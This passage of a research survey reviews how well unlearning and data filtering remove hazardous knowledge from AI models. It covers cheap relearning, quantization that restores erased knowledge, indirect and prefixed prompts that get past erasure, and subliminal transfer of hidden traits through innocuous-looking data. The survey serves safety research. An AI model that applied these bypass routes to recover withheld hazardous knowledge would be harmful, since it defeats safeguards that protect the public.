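*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested RMU and other methods on 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, RMU lowered accuracy on four-option questions about the erased concept to 22.8%, slightly below chance. But with earlier methods, accuracy returned to between 70% and 76% after brief retraining. The researchers suspected that these methods had missed the model's token embeddings. When they also edited the embeddings of a few tokens closely related to the concept, accuracy recovered to only 35% with their best method.

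In direct comparisons, models relearned withheld knowledge from less text after RMU than after filtering or localization. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model treated with RMU relearned biology after 13 million tokens, about a seventh of what the other methods required. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine after RMU took one thirteenth as much text as after token filtering with placeholders, but two thirds as much as after document filtering.

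A common explanation is that further training of a finished model suppresses knowledge without removing it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes safety training as often adding a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Similarly, training against an adversary in Song and Shmatikov's work suppressed identity information in a network's last layer but left it in the earlier ones.

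Unlearned knowledge can return even if nobody trains the model again. Developers usually compress a model before using it by rounding each parameter to one of a few values. Just as rounding could erase a small difference between two groups in a fair representation, it can erase the small difference between the original model and the edited one. For example, if unlearning changes a parameter from 0.5004 to 0.5006, both values round to 0.50 and the edit is lost.

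Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical unlearning edits were 47 to 828 times smaller than the rounding step used in compression. In their tests, compression restored a few percentage points of accuracy on the unwanted subject, and they cite earlier work that recovered up to 83% of it. Some methods survived compression, mostly because they had barely changed the model. Over a large set of experiments, these methods lowered accuracy on the unwanted subject by an average of only 1.6 points.

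Their remedy is to edit a small part of the model and make each change at least one rounding step in size. With this method, compression lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 4 points. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) gives the same explanation for why edits vanish. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead attributes the problem to rounding disturbing a precise combination of parameter values that the forgetting depends on. Both explanations can be true, since a model can lose an edit in either way.

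### Training against a subject from the start

Filtering withholds text on a subject from a model but doesn't train the model to do badly on that subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did both, filtering medical documents out of the ordinary training data and using the most medical ones to make the model worse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step on these documents with the sign of the gradient reversed, which made the model worse at predicting them. Fair representation learning also uses gradient reversal, but to worsen an adversary's guesses rather than the model's own predictions.

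They then trained each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. The table shows how many million tokens this took at each of three model sizes.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
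| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required just over 20 times as much text as document filtering, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. The largest model's ability to predict general text hardly changed. The model did somewhat worse on biology questions than the one with document filtering alone, but the damage to its medical knowledge was much greater.

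Two million tokens is still a small amount of text, roughly 20 short novels or 0.01% of the largest model's training data. Every method in the table eventually failed. In a longer test on medical questions, DETER had lost its lead over token filtering by the end, though it stayed ahead of document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, on a harmless subject, so nobody knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

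These results look inconsistent with the earlier ones. RMU did worse than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiment and better in this one, but Glarou and Jaggi applied it to an already filtered model. The token totals also differ. A small model needed 85 million tokens to relearn biology after weak filtering of Wikipedia, while a larger one needed 0.1 million to relearn medicine. Part of the reason may be that Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by picking up the style of PubMed papers, without learning much medicine. Ratios within one experiment are therefore more informative than token totals from different ones.

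### Zero information and fast relearning

A developer who proves that a model contains no information about a subject, a guarantee like those for fair representations, cannot conclude that the model will be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

Suppose an input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is X. A model outputs a · X, and its developer releases it with a = 0. The output is always zero, so it has no mutual information with the answer. If the developer also left all examples of the task out of the training data, the weights contain no information about those examples either. But the loss is (a − 1)²/2, whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 changes a to 1, which makes the model right every time.

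A slightly larger model, which outputs a · b · X, can be much harder to train. If the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, one training step is again enough. If a and b are both zero, the gradient is zero for both, so ordinary training never changes either of them. Despite this difference, both versions output zero before training and reveal equally little.

A model trained without any virology text may still have learned enough general biology and chemistry to pick up virology quickly. Mutual information doesn't measure this, because it describes what the model's outputs reveal now, and the speed of learning depends on how those outputs respond to changes in the model's parameters.

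Rosati and colleagues questioned the results of *Deep Ignorance*. A model can have many sets of weights that produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. They took the published filtered and unfiltered models, made an equivalent version of each with different weights, and trained all four for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on 100 new questions |
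|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rewriting sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues concluded that the original resistance results were "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

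That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The rewritten filtered model matched the released unfiltered one on the training questions but was still 6 points behind on new ones. With 100 questions and three runs, that gap could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't settle the matter. The researchers also did not report a rewritten version of the unfiltered model that learned faster. An equally favourable rewrite might have restored the unfiltered model's lead.

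The questions are also a problem, because Rosati and colleagues used the full set, in which choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. The filtered model's score of 45.3% could therefore reflect the question writers' habits more than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues had removed many of the guessable questions, and they trained their models on hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text rather than about 1,200 questions. The new experiment does not test whether filtered models resist training on large amounts of scientific text.

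It does show that a measured relearning time depends partly on the form in which the developer released the model's weights. The same objection applies to DETER. Glarou and Jaggi looked for the fastest training settings for each model but did not try equivalent forms of the weights, so DETER's 20-fold advantage might shrink if someone did.

Another of Rosati's experiments shows that fast relearning alone does not prove that unlearning failed. The researchers trained a very small language model to classify news articles by topic, then removed two of the four topics from it. The model took 252 steps on average to relearn them, while a version that had never been trained on any of the four topics needed only 75. A model can therefore learn a subject quickly without having retained it. The comparison is rough, because the second model was much worse at the topics that the first had kept.

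Filtering can slow relearning in practice, and Rosati and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But a guarantee would have to limit how fast the model can learn, and the limit would have to hold for every equivalent form of the model that someone could easily produce.

### What relearning costs

Maiwald and colleagues examined how much it costs to restore knowledge filtered out of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions of other proteins. The drop in performance on viral proteins was greater in larger models, although in the largest model most of it came from a single family of viruses. Restoring the lost performance also cost more for larger models, but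 even for the largest it took at most about $80 of computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable collection of text already exists. They also consider 10,000 training steps a modest obstacle, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

The text itself may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on fairly harmless documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Collecting hazardous documents could require rarer expertise. It is unknown how good such a collection would have to be, and this depends partly on how much a filtered model can infer from the related science left in its training data.

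## Rebuilding withheld knowledge from related knowledge

A model may be able to infer some of what its developer withheld, because related knowledge can act as a proxy for it, much as a postcode can for race. This could happen in three ways:

- The remaining text may imply a fact without stating it. If a developer deletes a company's founding year but keeps a report of its 50th anniversary in 2019, a model can still learn that the company dates from 1969.
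- The model may work something out from general knowledge. A model that has never seen a recipe for mayonnaise, but knows that egg yolk keeps oil and vinegar mixed, might come up with one.
- Text may pass on something it doesn't appear to contain. For example, a model can pick up a fondness for owls from lists of numbers that an owl-loving model wrote.

### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models infer facts that their training text only implies. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with made-up names. One statement gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km.

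One distance puts the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A second circle crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. No statement named the city, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so the models couldn't guess the answer from a nearby city. When the researchers asked which city each name stood for, the models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

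Another task required evidence from many more examples. Models saw individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 flips to tell the two cases apart with 90% confidence, but for 30 of 32 models, the researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities the model gave.

The models were much less reliable when the hidden pattern was more complex, such as a mixture of two arithmetic functions. Treutlein and colleagues therefore thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer hidden patterns in safety-relevant settings, where the inferences would be much more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and both models are now old.

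A filter that judges documents one at a time would let all of these distances through. Withheld facts may be harder to infer from ordinary training text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models apparently didn't reconstruct the missing subject from the general biology that remained in their training data, but those models were small, and a larger one might infer more from the same text. The tasks in *Connecting the Dots* involved only cities, coins and arithmetic, so they don't show that any model can reconstruct a hazardous fact.

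### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. The student then also preferred owls.

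van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect using 10,000 lists for each trait. One Qwen student, whose teacher had instructions to love Donald Trump, mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers. The figure for a control student, trained on lists from a model without such instructions, was about 0.06%. The lists themselves looked harmless. A simple probe could barely tell a teacher's lists from the control lists (AUC 0.53).

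Cloud and colleagues trace the effect to the shared starting point of teacher and student. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can work. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is b. Both parameters start at zero. Setting b to 1 creates a teacher that prefers owls and answers 1. If a student starts from zero and trains only to match that answer, gradient descent raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for owls. If a different model's answer is a + c, the same training leaves its b at zero, so it gains no preference for owls.

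Real models behave roughly like this. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million lists from a Qwen model that favored cats led Qwen students to name cats in 57% to 80% of answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

Matching teachers and students can also show almost no effect, as van der Weijden and colleagues found with Ministral, a third model they tested. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a trait fails to transfer if it can't be produced by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal states. A preference for raccoons is one example. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in small models whose parameters could all change during training, although some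 researchers had concluded that it occurs only when developers train a small add-on to the model.

Ordinary prose can carry a bias between different models more easily. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which biases passed between model families through text that never explicitly mentioned them. Jürß and Liò could often identify the subject of such a bias by averaging over the whole dataset, but did much less well when they didn't know which model had written it.

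A preference is much simpler than knowledge of virology. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a skill that no model could have learned from public text. They created a small neural network with random parameters that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples of its outputs. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed anything containing digits. A student model trained on this material made predictions that accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a linear formula fitted to real examples.

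But this worked only if the student was also given the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. A student given only the text accounted for none of the variation. Text alone was enough, however, to strengthen a skill the student already had. Training on 11,000 unrelated answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher.

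These experiments suggest that developers should be careful about training a cleaned model on text from an uncleaned one, though the experiments did not involve hazardous knowledge. An unlearned model is probably at greater risk from this than a filtered one, because it started as a copy of the model that still has the knowledge.

### Rediscovering a removed result

It is harder to test whether a model can work something out from general knowledge, because a model that gives the right answer may remember it. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed making a model unlearn a known result and then asking it to derive that result. The developer would also remove paraphrases, intermediate steps and any chain of facts that leads to the result. The model would get only basic axioms and tools, and a computer would check its work. For example, a model that had unlearned a standard method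 of searching text would have to write an efficient search program that passed hidden tests.

Yang's paper contains no experiments, and its proposal has two difficulties. The axioms of mathematics imply every theorem that can be proved from them, so the developer has to decide how far back the unlearning should go, and that choice determines how hard the test is. An apparent rediscovery might also still be recall if the unlearning only suppressed the result. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) turns the proposal into an experiment with different levels of hints and different ways of verifying the answers.

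Training a model only on old text avoids the problem that later knowledge may be suppressed rather than absent. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. It suggests testing such models on later ideas, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computation. It also repeats AI researcher Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

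Later knowledge can still leak in, for instance through a modern account of an old event. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this with questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. Wrong answers are evidence against a leak only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events, since a model that retained very little from its training would get both kinds wrong.

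Researchers can also test whether a model can produce results that nobody had published when its training data ended. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, then counted how many exactly matched materials in test data from after that date. Models produced more matches when more of the facts in their additional training data appeared only once.

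Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can go beyond their training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention two results from 2026 to which frontier models contributed: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and a solution of the equations of fluid flow that breaks down in finite time. Neither answer was in the training data. But a mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, so these successes are weaker evidence about whether a model could rebuild withheld knowledge of pathogens.

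### What erasing a concept does to its neighbors

A developer could remove the related knowledge as well, but this would take away abilities that users want. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied this trade-off in models that generate images from text. They proved that, under certain assumptions,

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L.

- κ measures entanglement, the share of the target concept's region of internal states that other concepts also occupy.
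- ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target.
- γ limits how far, on average, the edit moves the internal states for prompts about other concepts.
- L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the internal states move.

Suppose the target is "horse" and the original model always draws one on request. Erasure must lower the probability of drawing a horse by at least 1 − ε, so the internal states for horses must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. If donkeys and foals share some of those states, their states move too. Erasure and preservation therefore cannot both be perfect (ε = 0 and γ = 0) when κ is above zero.

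Going from horses to the average over other concepts requires another assumption. If donkeys share 80% of the horse region but account for only 1% of other prompts, erasing horses could ruin the output for donkey prompts and still do little damage on average across the other prompts.

Wang and colleagues compared thirteen methods on the image model Stable Diffusion, using dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. They also tried indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. The table shows five of the methods. The values in the last column are relative to the unmodified model.

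| Method | Direct requests blocked | Indirect prompts that produced the target | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods blocked more than 90% of direct requests while preserving more than 80% of related concepts. STEREO did more damage to related concepts when they were more entangled with the target. It preserved 32% of them when the target was a castle (κ about 0.27) and 2% when it was a dog (κ about 0.89). But SLD blocked the targets about as well as STEREO and did much less damage, so entanglement alone doesn't explain STEREO's losses.

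Like Zhao and Gordon's minimum for errors, the minimum in this theorem depends on the model. The estimated κ for castles was 0.27 in one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.72 in another. A model that represents two subjects more separately might therefore allow cleaner removal. Shilov and colleagues try to achieve this by reserving parameters for a subject during training. Wang and colleagues tested only objects, and harmful content might behave differently.

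An indirect description is a proxy for a concept's name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and logos. One description of a dog began "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". After erasure with MACE, one of the stronger methods, the model drew the target object in 1.4% of images when the prompt named it, but in 29.5% when the prompt described it at length. The unmodified model drew the object in 76.8% of images when given long descriptions.

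A model can fail to draw an erased concept for reasons other than the erasure. The unmodified model already failed to draw the right celebrity from 92.5% of long descriptions, so every erasure method scored well on those prompts. Erasure also reduced accuracy more for objects similar to the erased one than for random objects. The unmodified model drew both kinds correctly about 94% of the time, but after erasure with MACE, accuracy fell to 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones.

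### Harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge

In language models, knowledge related to a hazardous subject includes the science that protects people from it. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tried to separate the two by protecting the harmless knowledge first. The method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model and finds the directions that account for 95% of the activity in its internal states. It then allows only edits that do not act on those directions. If P is the projection that removes the protected directions, an edit ΔW becomes ΔW · P. For any internal state h that lies entirely within the protected directions, P · h is zero, so the edit has no effect.

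The protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which leaves the rest open to edits. But if the harmful use of a subject depends on those protected directions, the edit can't affect it.

Results on four small models were uneven. A Qwen model's compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but a Gemma model's fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both still answered all the matched harmless questions correctly. A second version of the method lowered Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge only from 41.1% to 39.1%.

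In another test, the edited Qwen model complied with 1.5% of harmful requests, but with 15.8% when a legitimate scientific example came first in the prompt. Lower compliance may also mean that a model has learned to decline rather than that it lacks the knowledge. The edited models resisted relearning in a test of 100 training steps, far fewer than the 10,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' work.

Even perfectly separating harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge might not be enough, because an edit that leaves all the harmless knowledge intact also leaves the pieces from which a model might rebuild the harmful knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez et al., 2025) argues that a model may combine pieces of information that each seem harmless into something harmful, and that removing those pieces could seriously affect beneficial uses. To take a harmless example, stopping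 a model from working out the recipe for mayonnaise might require removing what it knows about mixing oil and water, which would also make it worse at explaining salad dressing, paint and soap.

But a derivation that is possible in principle can still be difficult in practice. If it takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole derivation is right only 12% of the time. Eighteen independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one correct result, but the person asking would still have to find out which one is correct. A cook can check a mayonnaise recipe by tasting the result, and a programmer can check a search program by running it, but checking a claim in biology may take equipment, materials and skill.

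Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory describes discovery in general in a similar way. If 10% of a model's plausible new claims are true, it makes nine false ones for every true one. They don't apply this to withheld knowledge, but someone trying to rebuild a hazardous subject would face the same problem of sorting true claims from false ones.

This protection weakens as models improve. If accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the same 20-step derivation succeeds 82% of the time. A developer who relies on a derivation being difficult therefore has to retest it with each stronger model, and the tests have to include any tools that help the model check its work.
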